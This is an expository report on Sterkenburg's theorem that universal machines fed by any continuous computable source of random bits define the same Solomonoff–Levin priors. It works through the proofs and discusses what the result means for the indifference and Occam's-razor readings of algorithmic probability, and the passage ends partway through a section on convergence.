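# Tom Sterkenburg's generalized characterization of algorithmic probability

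## What algorithmic probability is

The algorithmic probability of a string of bits is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with that string when its input is an endless stream of fair coin tosses. A universal computer is one that can run any program. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea as a starting point for prediction in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made it rigorous a few years later. *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970), a survey by Zvonkin and Levin, gives an early account.

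Algorithmic probability is usually defined using a fair coin. In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (2017), Tom Sterkenburg proves that a large family of other random sources yields exactly the same class of probability assignments. This result matters philosophically because people who defend algorithmic probability as an expression of indifference between possibilities, or as a formal Occam's razor, seem to rely heavily on the coin being fair.

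Sterkenburg is a philosopher of induction and machine learning at LMU Munich. He wrote the paper during his doctorate at the University of Groningen and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. He included its results in his thesis, Sterkenburg (2018), *Universal Prediction*, which examines whether a universal method of prediction can exist. He discusses them again in Sterkenburg (2026), *Solomonoff Induction*, a chapter that is sceptical of the larger claims people make for the theory.

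### Strings, measures and machines

A string is a finite row of 0s and 1s, possibly empty. The objects of prediction are infinite sequences of bits, and one assigns probabilities to them through their beginnings: μ(x) stands for the probability that the sequence starts with the string x. Such an assignment μ is a measure if it gives the empty string probability 1 and if, for every string x,

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x).

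After x comes either a 0 or a 1, and the two cases divide the probability of x between them with nothing left over.

Fair coin flips correspond to the uniform measure λ, which gives every string of length n the probability 2^-n. A bent coin that lands on 1 two times out of three corresponds to another measure, under which the string 110 has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. A measure is continuous if no single infinite sequence has positive probability, so a measure that puts all its probability on the sequence 010101… is not continuous. The bent coin's measure is continuous because even its most likely sequence, all 1s, has probability zero. The probability that the first n tosses all land on 1 is (2/3)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

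A measure is computable if a program can calculate its values to any requested accuracy. Semicomputability is weaker, requiring only a program that produces fractions that never decrease and that approach the true value from below. The program need not calculate how far each fraction is from that value.

The computers in the definition are monotone machines, which read a stream of input bits and write a stream of output bits that they cannot change once written. Sterkenburg adopts Levin's formal definition, which treats a monotone machine as a set of pairs, each an input string with an output string, such that some program can list all the pairs. The only other requirement is that if one input string is the beginning of another, one of their two outputs must be the beginning of the other, so reading more input can lengthen the output but cannot change the bits already written.

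If the input of a machine M comes at random from a measure μ, the output is random too. The transformation μ_M gives the probability, for each string y, that the output begins with y. For fair coin flips it comes to

λ_M(y) = the sum of 2^-|x| over all minimal inputs x for y,

where |x| is the length of x. An input is minimal for y if it makes M write y, perhaps with more after it, while no shorter beginning of that input does.

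### A machine that loses probability

Suppose a machine M reads one bit. If the bit is 0, M writes 0s forever. If the bit is 1, M writes a single 1 and reads a second bit. If the second bit is 0, M stops. If it is 1, M keeps writing 1s forever.

| Input begins with | Probability | Complete output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0000… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 1111… |

The output begins with 1 whenever the first input bit is 1, so λ_M(1) = 1/2. It begins with 11 only when the first two input bits are 11, so λ_M(11) = 1/4, and it never begins with 10. Hence λ_M(10) + λ_M(11) = 1/4, but this sum would have to be 1/2 if λ_M were a measure. The difference of 1/4 is the probability that M writes 1 and then nothing more.

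So λ_M is only a semimeasure, which means that the empty string has probability at most 1 and the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions add up to at most the probability of the string itself. For a measure, both would be equalities. Levin originally accounted for the missing probability by treating λ_M as a measure over finite and infinite sequences together, so that the finite output 1 has its own probability of 1/4. The mathematics is the same either way. Prediction is a little odd, though, because once the output has begun with 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 0, and there is no next bit with probability 1/2.

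With a machine this simple, one could work out how much probability is lost and rescale the numbers. In general, one cannot tell whether a machine that has stopped producing output has finished or is still calculating. But one can always run M for t steps on all inputs up to length t, add up the probability of the inputs that have led to y so far, and repeat with a larger t, as Zvonkin and Levin do in their proof. The totals increase towards λ_M(y), so λ_M is semicomputable.

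Levin also proved the converse, that every semicomputable semimeasure is λ_M for some monotone machine M. The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the strings. Each string's region lies inside the regions of its prefixes, is as large as the current approximation to the string's probability, and grows as the approximation improves. The machine reads its random input as the binary expansion of a point in the interval and writes the longest string whose region it has so far found to contain that point.

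### Why Levin put up with the loss

One could avoid the leak by admitting only machines that keep writing forever with probability 1. Their transformations of λ are exactly the computable measures. But no computable measure dominates all the others, and Levin wanted a class with a member that does. One semimeasure dominates another if, for some constant c > 0, it assigns every string at least c times the value the other assigns.

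There are only countably many computable measures, so they can be combined in a weighted sum that gives each a positive weight. This sum dominates every computable measure, because it is at least that measure times its weight. But the sum is not computable, whatever the weights, because no computable measure dominates all the others. One proof of this adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg's thesis starts from the same argument.

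No computable measure dominates all computable measures. Suppose a computable measure ρ did. Then it would dominate λ, so every string would have positive probability under ρ. A program could then build a sequence bit by bit, each time choosing a next bit whose probability under ρ, given the bits so far, is below 0.6. At least one of the two bits always qualifies, and the program can find one because ρ is computable. The first n bits of the sequence have a probability under ρ of less than 0.6^n. The measure that puts all its probability on this sequence gives the same n bits probability 1, and it is computable because a program generates the sequence. Since 0.6^n eventually drops below any fixed positive fraction, ρ does not dominate this measure.

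If one keeps proper measures, relaxing computability to semicomputability gains nothing because, as Marcus Hutter (2005) points out in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, every semicomputable measure is already computable. Under a measure, the probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to 1. Approximating the probabilities of all but one of these strings from below therefore approximates the remaining probability from above, and with bounds on both sides its value is computable. The upper bound disappears only if the probabilities may sum to less than 1. Putnam's construction then breaks down, since the program can no longer certify that a bit has low probability.

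Sterkenburg compares this with a familiar step in the theory of computation. No program can list exactly the programs that give an answer on every input, but a program can list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. Likewise, a program can list all monotone machines, including silent ones, and therefore all semicomputable semimeasures. This list is enough to construct a semimeasure that dominates all the others.

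### The universal machine and its prior

Let M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on be a list of all monotone machines. Each machine M_e has a code c_e, a string of bits, and no code is the beginning of another. The universal machine U reads a code and then treats the rest of its input exactly as the machine with that code would. Sterkenburg calls this universality "by adjunction", because the code is placed before the ordinary input. A looser notion of universality requires only that U can reproduce what every other machine does, using inputs that are longer by at most a fixed number of bits for each machine. The theorem in the 2017 paper concerns universality by adjunction.

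The semimeasure λ_U is the Solomonoff–Levin prior, called the "a priori semimeasure" in the 2017 paper. Strictly, there are many such priors, because the list can be ordered and the codes chosen in different ways.

One can take λ_U apart by asking how the input might begin. The coin flips spell out the code c_e with probability 2^-|c_e|, and they can never spell out two codes at once. The flips that come after the code are still fair and independent of it. So M_e receives coin flips like any other machine, and its output begins with y with probability λ_(M_e)(y). Adding up over all the machines gives

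λ_U(y) = Σ_e 2^-|c_e| λ_(M_e)(y).

The prior is a weighted sum of the semimeasures λ_(M_e), with more weight on machines that have shorter codes. Under suitable conditions on the weights, the priors are exactly the functions that can be written as such sums.

Dominance now follows from Levin's converse, by which any semicomputable semimeasure ν is λ_(M_e) for some e. Dropping every other term of the sum leaves λ_U(y) ≥ 2^-|c_e| ν(y) for every string y, where the factor 2^-|c_e| does not depend on y. For example, suppose the toy machine above has a code of 10 bits. It gives any row of two or more 1s probability 1/4, so λ_U gives such a row at least 2^-10 × 1/4 = 2^-12. This bound holds even for a row of a million 1s, to which the uniform measure gives probability 2^-1,000,000.

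Since a program can approximate every term of the sum from below, λ_U is semicomputable and so belongs to the class it dominates. It is not computable, because otherwise the bit-by-bit construction would apply to it too. Any two Solomonoff–Levin priors dominate each other, so they differ by at most a constant factor, though the constant may be very large. Rescaling λ_U can turn it into a proper measure, which according to Hutter is still dominant but no longer semicomputable. A program can still approximate its values, but the approximations may go down as well as up.

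### Prediction and randomness

The two founders wanted this prior for different purposes, and Solomonoff's was prediction. He treated induction as the problem of extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols and proposed four models for it. In one of them, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs with which a universal Turing machine produces it. By his own account, the 1964 article contains few rigorous results. The main rigorous result came later, in 1978.

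As a predictor, λ_U assigns probability λ_U(xb)/λ_U(x) to the bit b following the string x. Solomonoff's convergence theorem states that if the data come from an unknown computable measure μ, the difference between the predicted and true probabilities goes to zero with probability 1 under μ.

The proof uses dominance to bound the total prediction error. If c_e is the code of a machine with λ_(M_e) = μ, then μ(x)/λ_U(x) is at most 2^|c_e|, so its natural logarithm is at most about 0.69 |c_e|. This logarithm is a sum of contributions, one from each prediction so far, and the expected contribution of each prediction is at least twice its expected squared error. The expected squared errors therefore add up to at most about 0.35 |c_e|. With a code of 100 bits, the total is at most 35 over infinitely many predictions. Because the total is finite, the expected squared errors must go to zero. The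 theorem doesn't give a number of predictions after which they will be good, and some large errors may come late.

Peter Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, illustrates this generality with a sequence of decimal digits in which every second digit comes from π and the others come from a fair ten-sided lottery. With probability 1, the predicted probabilities approach 1 for the correct digit of π and 1/10 for each possible outcome of the lottery. The predictor needs no prior information about π or the sequence's two-part structure.

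Levin came to the same object from the study of randomness. Statisticians ask which measure could have randomly generated a given sequence. Zvonkin and Levin argue that if we know nothing about the sequence beforehand, the weakest claim we can make is that it is random with respect to the universal semimeasure λ_U. By dominance, any event that is very improbable under λ_U is also very improbable, up to a constant factor, under every other semicomputable semimeasure, so evidence against λ_U is evidence against all of them. They thought λ_U matched what people mean by "a priori probability", but warned that it was hard to base mathematical statistics on it because nobody can compute its values.

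They also showed that after n zeros in a row, the prior gives a probability of roughly 1/n that the next bit is a 1, for most n. In a footnote, they apply this to the sunrise. If we knew only that the sun had been rising for 10,000 years, the probability that it will fail to rise tomorrow would be about 1 in 3,650,000. We should not draw that conclusion, because we know more about the sun than that.

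## The theorem that other sources of random bits define the same priors

If a universal machine receives random bits from a source other than a fair coin, the probabilities of its outputs still form a semimeasure. In the 2017 paper, Sterkenburg proves that for any source given by a continuous computable measure, these semimeasures are exactly the Solomonoff–Levin priors. Such sources include every bent coin whose chance of landing on 1 is a computable number strictly between 0 and 1, and some sources in which each bit depends on the bits before it.

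Theorem 2 of the paper compares two such measures, μ and μ′. Whatever semimeasure a universal machine U produces from μ, some universal machine V produces from μ′, as long as U is compatible with μ:

μ_U = μ′_V.

Letting one of the two measures be the uniform measure λ gives Corollary 3. For every continuous computable measure μ,

{μ_U : U universal and compatible with μ} = {λ_U : U universal}.

A universal machine U is compatible with μ if μ(c_e) > 0 for every machine code c_e that U uses. Every universal machine is compatible with λ and with the bent coins just mentioned, because these measures give every string positive probability. The condition matters for a source in which, say, every second bit is always 0 and the others are fair coin flips. This measure is continuous, but the string 01 has probability zero. If all of U's codes begin with 01, U never receives a code and never writes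 anything, so μ_U is zero on every string and can't be a Solomonoff–Levin prior. (A footnote in Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter has the condition the wrong way round.)

### Equal classes, different members

Corollary 3 equates two classes of semimeasures. It does not imply that μ_U = λ_U for any particular machine U, and in general μ_U and λ_U differ.

For example, suppose that U's code for the machine that writes 1s forever is the single bit 1, and that the codes of all other machines begin with 000. An input that begins with 01 or 001 then produces nothing. If the input consists of fair coin flips, the output begins with 1 with probability at least 1/2 and at most 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. If the input comes from a coin that lands on 1 two times out of three, that probability is at least 2/3. So μ_U and λ_U are different priors. By the theorem, μ_U equals λ_V for some other universal machine V, whose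 codes are arranged differently.

Changing the source therefore changes which machine goes with which prior, while the collection of priors stays the same.

### Producing any semimeasure from any continuous source

The proof starts from a more general form of Levin's result about fair coin flips. For any continuous computable measure μ and any semicomputable semimeasure ν, there is a monotone machine M such that μ_M = ν. In the thesis, Sterkenburg derives this from two theorems in Zvonkin and Levin's *The Complexity of Finite Objects*. The first is that some machine turns bits from μ into fair coin flips, and the second is that some machine turns fair coin flips into ν. Feeding the first machine's output into the second gives M.

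Sterkenburg also gives a direct construction, adapted from one that Adam Day published for the fair coin. Suppose the source is the coin that lands on 1 with probability 2/3, and we want the probability that the output begins with 0 to be 1/2. To choose inputs whose probabilities add up to 1/2, we go through the possible inputs in order of length and take as much probability as we can without exceeding 1/2.

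The input 1 has probability 2/3, which is more than the 1/2 we need, so we take the input 0, which has probability 1/3. This leaves 1/6 to find. Both inputs of length two that begin with 1 are too likely, since even the less likely one, 10, has probability 2/9. At length three we can take 101, which has probability 4/27 and brings the total to 13/27. Longer inputs have to supply the remaining 1/54.

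| Input added | Its probability | Total so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 101 | 4/27 | 13/27 | 1/54 |
| 10001 | 4/243 | 121/243 | 1/486 |
| 1000001 | 4/2187 | 1093/2187 | 1/4374 |

No finite set of inputs has probability 1/2, because the probability of any finite set is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3. But the infinite list has probability exactly 1/2, because the amount missing from 1/2 shrinks to a ninth of its size with every two extra bits.

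In this case, the machine writes 0 if the first input bit is 0. If the first bit is 1, it counts the 0s before the next 1 and writes 0 if their number is odd. Together, these inputs have half the probability, so the machine can write 1 for the rest, where the number is even. This turns biased coin flips into one fair flip, and the machine can repeat the process on the rest of the input to make another.

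In general, a program has only approximations to the target ν(y), not a known value like 1/2. These approximations rise as it calculates, so it builds M in stages. At each stage it takes one output string y and compares the current approximation to ν(y) with the total probability of the inputs it has already assigned to y. If the total is too small, it assigns more inputs to y, using longer strings at each new stage. Because the approximations never fall, the program never has to take an input back.

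For an output such as 01, the program may use only inputs that it has already assigned to 0 and not yet to 00 or 01. This keeps the machine monotone. These inputs don't run out, because ν(00) + ν(01) is at most ν(0).

The construction needs μ to be computable because the program has to calculate the probabilities of the inputs, and continuous because the pieces have to become small enough to fill any gap. To see that continuity ensures this, suppose that for some δ > 0 there were strings of every length with probability at least δ. Any beginning of such a string would also have probability at least δ, so these strings would form an infinite binary tree. Such a tree contains an infinite path, and the sequence along this path would itself have probability at least δ, which continuity rules out.

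A single sequence with positive probability (an atom) can make the target impossible to reach. Consider a source that produces 111… with probability 2/3 and otherwise produces fair coin flips. If a machine's output on the input 111… begins with 0, then its output begins with 0 with probability at least 2/3, and otherwise with probability at most 1/3. No machine can make this probability 1/2, because no machine can divide the atom between two outputs.

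### When the input changes with the code

Levin's result concerns all monotone machines, and the theorem concerns only universal ones. A universal machine U reads a code c_e and then runs M_e on the bits that follow. The probabilities of these bits are

μ^c(x) = μ(cx)/μ(c),

where c is the code. If ν_e denotes the transformation of this conditional measure by M_e when c is c_e, then

μ_U(y) = Σ_e μ(c_e) ν_e(y).

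For fair coin flips, the bits after the code are again fair coin flips, so ν_e is just λ_(M_e). A biased coin is just as easy to handle because its flips are independent. But suppose the source's first bit is a fair coin flip and each later bit matches that first bit with probability 2/3. The machine then receives mostly 1s after a code that begins with 1 and mostly 0s after a code that begins with 0. A machine that copies its input to its output would therefore contribute a different semimeasure to the sum depending on the first bit of its code.

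This makes it unclear whether every semicomputable semimeasure still appears among the ν_e. Given a target ν and a code c_e, Levin's construction provides a machine that produces ν from the bits after c_e. But that machine has its own code, and the bits after that code may have different probabilities, in which case the machine produces something other than ν. Building another machine for those probabilities leads to the same problem.

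We need a machine that produces ν from the bits after its own code. Sterkenburg gets one from the Recursion Theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any e, Levin's construction gives a machine that produces ν from the bits after c_e. Let g(e) be that machine's number in the list of all monotone machines. A program can compute g, because it can carry out the construction for any e. The Recursion Theorem therefore guarantees that for some number ê, M_ê and M_g(ê) are the same machine. By the definition of g, this machine produces ν from the bits after c_ê, which are the bits on which U runs M_ê. Hence ν_ê = ν.

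Informally, the Recursion Theorem lets us write a program that uses its own code number. Here the program looks up its own code, works out the probabilities of the bits that follow it, and runs Levin's construction for those probabilities.

According to Sterkenburg's thesis, Kleene found the theorem while trying to apply a diagonal argument to the partial computable functions, and the clearest proof presents it as a diagonal argument that fails. The proof uses a table with one row for each program that computes machine numbers and one column for each number j. Row i contains the machines whose numbers program i computes from j = 1, 2, 3, ..., with a silent machine wherever the program gives no answer. The proof then replaces each machine on the diagonal, say number k, with machine number g(k). If g always led to a different machine, the new list would differ from every row of the table. But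 a program can compute the new list, so the list is one of the rows. Where that row crosses the diagonal, the replacement is the same machine as the original.

So every semicomputable semimeasure appears in the sum for μ_U, which is the fixed-point lemma of the 2017 paper. The lemma relies on compatibility, since one cannot condition on a code of probability zero, and the thesis adds this assumption explicitly. Compatibility also makes all the weights μ(c_e) positive, and they add up to at most 1 because no code is the beginning of another, so μ_U is a universal mixture. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) had shown in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the universal mixtures are exactly the Solomonoff–Levin priors, so μ_U is one of these priors.

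### New codes for a new source

We must still show the other direction, that any given prior can be obtained from any given source. Given μ_U and a second measure μ′, we want a universal machine V that produces the same semimeasure from μ′. V cannot simply keep U's codes, because μ′ may give them different probabilities and hence different weights in the sum.

Sterkenburg finds new codes using a version of Levin's construction for machines that produce one complete output and stop. This version is simpler because it doesn't have to nest the inputs for longer outputs within those for shorter ones. The machines are prefix-free, meaning they never accept two inputs where one is the beginning of the other. For any continuous computable source and any semicomputable assignment of probabilities, totaling at most 1, to complete strings, some prefix-free machine produces each string with its assigned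 probability when the source supplies its input.

Let the strings be U's codes, and assign each code c_e the probability μ(c_e). The result is a prefix-free machine T that produces c_e with probability μ(c_e) when its input comes from μ′. T may have many inputs t_(e,1), t_(e,2) and so on that produce c_e. Their probabilities under μ′ add up to μ(c_e), and they replace c_e as codes.

For example, suppose that μ is the fair coin, μ′ is the bent coin, which lands on 1 two times out of three, and one of U's codes is the single bit 0, with weight 1/2. T can replace this code with infinitely many, increasingly long codes, 0, 101, 10001, 1000001 and so on, because their probabilities under the bent coin add up to 1/2.

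After a new code t, V receives bits with the probabilities given by μ′ after t. Levin's construction provides a machine N_t that turns these bits into the semimeasure ν_e that M_e contributed to U. V reads t and then runs N_t. Adding up over all the new codes gives

μ′_V(y) = Σ_e Σ_i μ′(t_(e,i)) ν_e(y) = Σ_e μ(c_e) ν_e(y) = μ_U(y).

### Why the new machine might not be universal

V now has the right output probabilities, but Theorem 2 also requires V to be universal, so it must be able to imitate every monotone machine input by input. The construction guarantees only that the machines N_t produce certain semimeasures, and many different machines can produce the same semimeasure.

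A machine that converts bent coin flips into fair ones can produce a Solomonoff–Levin prior without being universal in the sense of the theorem. Let V convert its input by the rule about odd and even numbers of 0s and pass the resulting fair bits to U. If μ′ is the bent coin's distribution, then μ′_V = λ_U. But the rule turns both 0 and 101 into the same fair bit, and V processes later input the same way after either. So there is no code after which V simply copies its input, which a universal machine must be able to do because some monotone machine does it.

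Proposition 2 of the 2017 paper shows in general that for every continuous computable measure μ and every semicomputable semimeasure ν, some non-universal machine M has μ_M = ν. The proof changes Levin's construction so that it uses only very long inputs. With fair coin flips, for example, a probability of 1/2 can come from the single input 0 or from 512 different inputs of length 10. When the construction first handles an output string, it finds an input that makes a fixed universal machine write that string, and then uses only inputs that are longer by a margin. This margin grows without limit from one output string to the next, so no fixed number of extra bits covers the difference between M and the universal machine, and M is not universal even in the looser sense. The output probabilities stay the same because they depend on the total probability of the inputs, not on their individual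 lengths.

It follows that we cannot tell from a prior whether the machine that produced it was universal. Even if μ′_V is a Solomonoff–Levin prior, V need not be universal.

We can repair this by making one of the machines N_t universal. Let U_0 be any universal machine, and suppose that at some code t we can substitute U_0 for N_t without changing the semimeasure that V produces there. V can then imitate any monotone machine if its input is t, followed by U_0's code for that machine and then the machine's own input. Joining t to each of U_0's codes gives a longer code for every monotone machine. These longer codes replace t, so V satisfies the definition of universality.

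In the bent coin example, such a place is easy to find. When U_0 runs directly on bent coin flips, it produces a semicomputable semimeasure. By Levin's original result, this semimeasure is λ_(M_e) for some e. So at one of the strings that V treats as a code for M_e, V can stop converting its input and run U_0 directly on the bent coin flips without changing the probabilities.

For measures in general, both sides of the required equation vary with e. The semimeasure that U_0 produces depends on the new code t_(e,1), and the semimeasure it must match depends on the old code c_e. Sterkenburg therefore uses the Recursion Theorem a second time. Let g(e) now be the number of a machine that takes the bits after c_e under μ and produces what U_0 produces from the bits after t_(e,1) under μ′. Since c_e has positive probability under μ, T has at least one input for it, so t_(e,1) exists for every e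 and g is always defined. The Recursion Theorem gives an ê with M_ê = M_g(ê), and at t_(ê,1) the substitution changes nothing. The new list of machines differs from the old one in only one place, so a program can still generate it.

Wood and colleagues overlooked this difficulty when they showed that every universal mixture is a Solomonoff–Levin prior. Their proof pairs a list of all semicomputable semimeasures with a list of machines that produce them, and they assume that the second list contains every monotone machine. Sterkenburg points this out in a footnote and notes that the same repair works. With a fair coin, the repair doesn't require the Recursion Theorem, because λ_(U_0) already appears in the list of semimeasures and U_0 can be put at the same position in the list of machines. Their result therefore still holds, as does the step of Sterkenburg's argument that relies on it.

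### The version for complete outputs

A parallel theorem holds for prefix-free machines. A monotone machine gives each string the probability that a possibly endless output begins with it, whereas a prefix-free machine gives each string the probability of being the whole output. With a prefix-free machine, the strings 1 and 11 are therefore separate outcomes, and the probabilities of all strings sum to at most 1.

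A universal prefix-free machine can read a code for any prefix-free machine and then behave as that machine does on the rest of the input. Universal machines that take fair coin flips as input define a class of discrete priors. Proposition 6 of the paper is that any continuous computable measure gives the same class, again provided it gives positive probability to every machine code. The proof follows the same steps.

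## Whether the prior expresses indifference or a preference for simplicity

In 1964 Solomonoff gave two reasons for taking his model of prediction seriously, and both depend on how probable the machine's inputs are. One is the principle of indifference, by which all possibilities get the same probability when no evidence favours any of them. Solomonoff regarded the input as the cause of the output we observe, and Sterkenburg quotes him as saying that for inputs of the same length "we have no a priori reason to prefer one rather than the other". The other reason is Occam's razor, which he took to mean that simpler hypotheses, those with shorter descriptions, are more likely.

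The indifference concerns inputs, which matters because someone who was indifferent between all outputs of the same length would predict with the uniform measure itself, and after a million 0s would still expect a 1 with probability 1/2. Indifference about a universal machine's inputs leads to definite expectations about its outputs, because some outputs come from many more inputs than others.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use this fact to derive the preference for simplicity from indifference. They give each of the 2^ℓ inputs of length ℓ the same probability, 2^-ℓ. Suppose an input of k bits makes the machine write x. Whatever bits come next, the output still begins with x, so all 2^(ℓ-k) ways of extending the input to length ℓ also produce x. Together they have probability 2^(ℓ-k) × 2^-ℓ = 2^-k. With ℓ = 10, a 3-bit input can be extended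 to 128 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and a 7-bit input to only 8. Short descriptions therefore get more probability, although the derivation doesn't assume a preference for them. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote a textbook on the subject, also say they can prove the widespread belief that the better a theory compresses the data, the better it predicts new data. In the same passage, which Sterkenburg quotes in his thesis, they say that compression is "almost always the best strategy".

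The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest input that makes a universal machine write a given string. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the shortest input dominates the sum that defines the prior, so a string of complexity K has a probability of about 2^-K. This is correct up to a constant factor for prefix-free machines, but Sterkenburg notes that for monotone machines it fails even up to a constant factor. A string's probability can also come from many long descriptions, so "simple" has to cover such strings too.

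### Replacing the fair coin

Both readings compare inputs by their length. Indifference requires inputs of equal length to have equal probability, and λ is the only measure with this property, since the probabilities of the 2^n strings of length n must sum to 1. Occam's razor requires shorter inputs to have more probability than longer ones. Some other measures also satisfy this, such as a source whose first bit is 1 with probability 0.51 and whose later bits are fair coin flips, though a coin with the same bias on every flip does not.

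| Input | Probability with a fair coin | Probability with a coin that gives 1 two times out of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 00 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 4/9 |

The input 0 is twice as probable as the input 11 with the fair coin, but less probable than 11 with the bent coin. The bent coin also makes 11 four times as probable as 00, which has the same length. If a machine writes one string only on inputs that begin with 0 and another only on inputs that begin with 11, the string with the longer description is more probable with the bent coin.

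Yet by the theorem, universal machines define the same class of priors with either coin supplying their input. Sterkenburg concludes that the choice of the uniform measure is "only circumstantial". We can define the same priors without it, and that definition includes neither the equal treatment of equally long inputs nor the advantage of short ones. He therefore regards both features as artifacts of one way of defining the priors.

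Sterkenburg writes that his result undermines the two readings "insofar as they indeed hinge on the uniform measure", so he does not claim to have refuted them outright.

Part of the Occam reading does not depend on which measure is used. Under any measure, an input is at least as probable as every longer input that begins with it, as 1 and 11 illustrate in the table. Under any continuous measure, only finitely many inputs have a probability above a given positive level, so very long inputs are always improbable. But this is a weak kind of simplicity, because anyone who spreads probability over an infinite list of rival hypotheses must give small probabilities to all but finitely many of them, whether or not the list has anything to do with simplicity.

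### Fixing one natural machine

A defender of the two readings can answer that the theorem concerns the whole class of priors, while someone making predictions uses only one. The version of this answer below is this report's own, not a published response to Sterkenburg, though Rathmanner and Hutter argued for its main premise six years before his paper appeared.

Suppose we have good reason to regard one universal machine U as natural. With U fixed, the fair coin and the bent coin still give different priors, λ_U and μ_U. Indifference supports choosing λ_U, because we have no reason to expect a 1 rather than a 0 at any position in the input, and λ is the only measure that stays the same when we swap 0 and 1 at whichever position we choose. λ_U also favours strings with short descriptions on U.

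By the theorem, λ_U is also μ_V for some other machine V. But V must compensate for the biased coin, perhaps with codes as odd as the infinite list 0, 101, 10001, ... that replaced a one-bit code in the proof. The defender can say that an unnatural definition of λ_U doesn't discredit the natural one.

This answer exposes a gap in Sterkenburg's argument, because a feature visible in only one representation need not be an artifact of it. In binary, even numbers are the ones that end in 0. In base three, the last digit does not tell us whether a number is even, but evenness is still a genuine property of the number because we can define it without mentioning digits. This defence needs either a definition of simplicity that mentions no particular machine or a good argument for one machine.

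Rathmanner and Hutter try to justify a choice of machine. They accept that for any string, however complex, some universal machine has a one-bit description of it. They call this a philosophical nuisance, because it happens only on machines designed for the purpose, like a computer with a long arbitrary number built into its hardware. They suggest calling a machine natural if an agreed reference machine can imitate it with a short program. A machine with a complicated string built in would fail this test, because the imitating program would have to contain the string. But they admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

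Indifference cannot settle the matter either. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves show how much it depends on what we count as the possibilities. Suppose we draw 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. If we are indifferent between the possible numbers of black balls, 500 black balls are as likely as 0. If we are indifferent between the possible sequences of colours, 500 are about 2.7 × 10^299 times as likely as 0, because that many sequences contain 500 black balls and only one contains none. Similarly, indifference about the inputs of U leads to a different prior than indifference about the inputs of V.

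The theory of algorithmic probability does not help us choose a universal machine, because Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds for all of them. Sterkenburg points out that someone who thinks only a few machines capture real simplicity would need a stronger theorem, one that holds for those machines alone, to show that the predictions are reliable because of simplicity. In his 2026 chapter, he adds that arguments for a particular machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", or assumptions about which patterns the data will follow.

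Some people who use algorithmic probability, such as the physicist Markus Müller, hold that no universal machine is the correct one. In *Law without law* (2019), Müller proposes that algorithmic probability gives the chances of what an observer will experience next. One may calculate with any machine, provided one keeps to it, but the theory's predictions are only those that hold for every machine. For example, Müller proves that if a computable regularity that can always continue has held at every step so far, the probability that it holds at the next step approaches 1. This is true for every machine, though how quickly the probability approaches 1 depends on the machine. On this view the theory consists of the whole class of priors, so Sterkenburg's theorem applies to it directly, and using another continuous computable source of bits would not change the theory.

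### The invariance theorem and its limits

The usual reason to hope that the choice of machine hardly matters is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff indicated in 1964 and Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin stated independently in the following years. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that the Kolmogorov complexities of any string on the two machines differ by at most c bits.

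The theorem holds because each machine can simulate the other. If U's code for V has 100 bits, we can put this code in front of any description for V and get a description for U. So a string's shortest description on U is at most 100 bits longer than on V. The priors λ_U and λ_V dominate each other for the same reason.

For two fixed machines, a difference of 100 bits becomes negligible compared with the length of the string as the string grows. But if we fix the string and then choose the second machine, the two can disagree by any factor. Take any universal machine U. The probabilities that λ_U gives to the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits add up to at most 1, so at least one of these strings, x, has a probability of at most 2^-1,000,000. Build a machine V that uses the single bit 1 as the code for a machine that writes x. Let V also encode every monotone machine by putting a 0 in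 front of U's code for it. V is universal, and λ_V(x) is at least 1/2.

Predictions can differ just as sharply. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers what we should expect after a row of 0s. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever, since the second has to count. But on some universal machines, the program that switches to 1s is shorter.

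Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and we have already observed it, or if it is blue and we have not. All the emeralds we have seen are both green and grue, and Goodman asked why we expect the next one to be green.

Suppose, for example, that a machine's code for writing ten 0s and then 1s forever is the single bit 1, and that all its other codes begin with 000. With fair coin flips as input, the output begins with ten 0s and a 1 with probability at least 1/2. It begins with ten 0s with probability at most 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. So after ten 0s, this prior gives a 1 a probability of at least 4/5. This agrees with Occam's razor if simplicity is measured by code length on this machine.

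Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short strings. They recommend putting everything we already know in front of the data, so that the string is long from the start. But how long the string must be depends on the constant c, and we can always find machines for which c is larger. Sterkenburg also notes that even for two fixed machines, the invariance theorem doesn't imply that the predictions converge on every sequence.

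One notion of simplicity, how fast complexity grows along an infinite sequence, does not depend on the choice of machine. For an endless sequence of 0s, the shortest description never exceeds some fixed length, however many 0s we ask for. For typical coin flips, it grows by about one bit per flip. The defender can therefore define simplicity without referring to a particular machine, but the definition applies only to infinite sequences, and we always have to predict from a finite string.

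### Convergence or computability

A defender can still argue that the choice of machine is subjective but that its influence fades in the long run. Solomonoff's convergence theorem implies that, on data from a computable measure, the predictions of any two Solomonoff–Levin priors converge to each other with probability 1.

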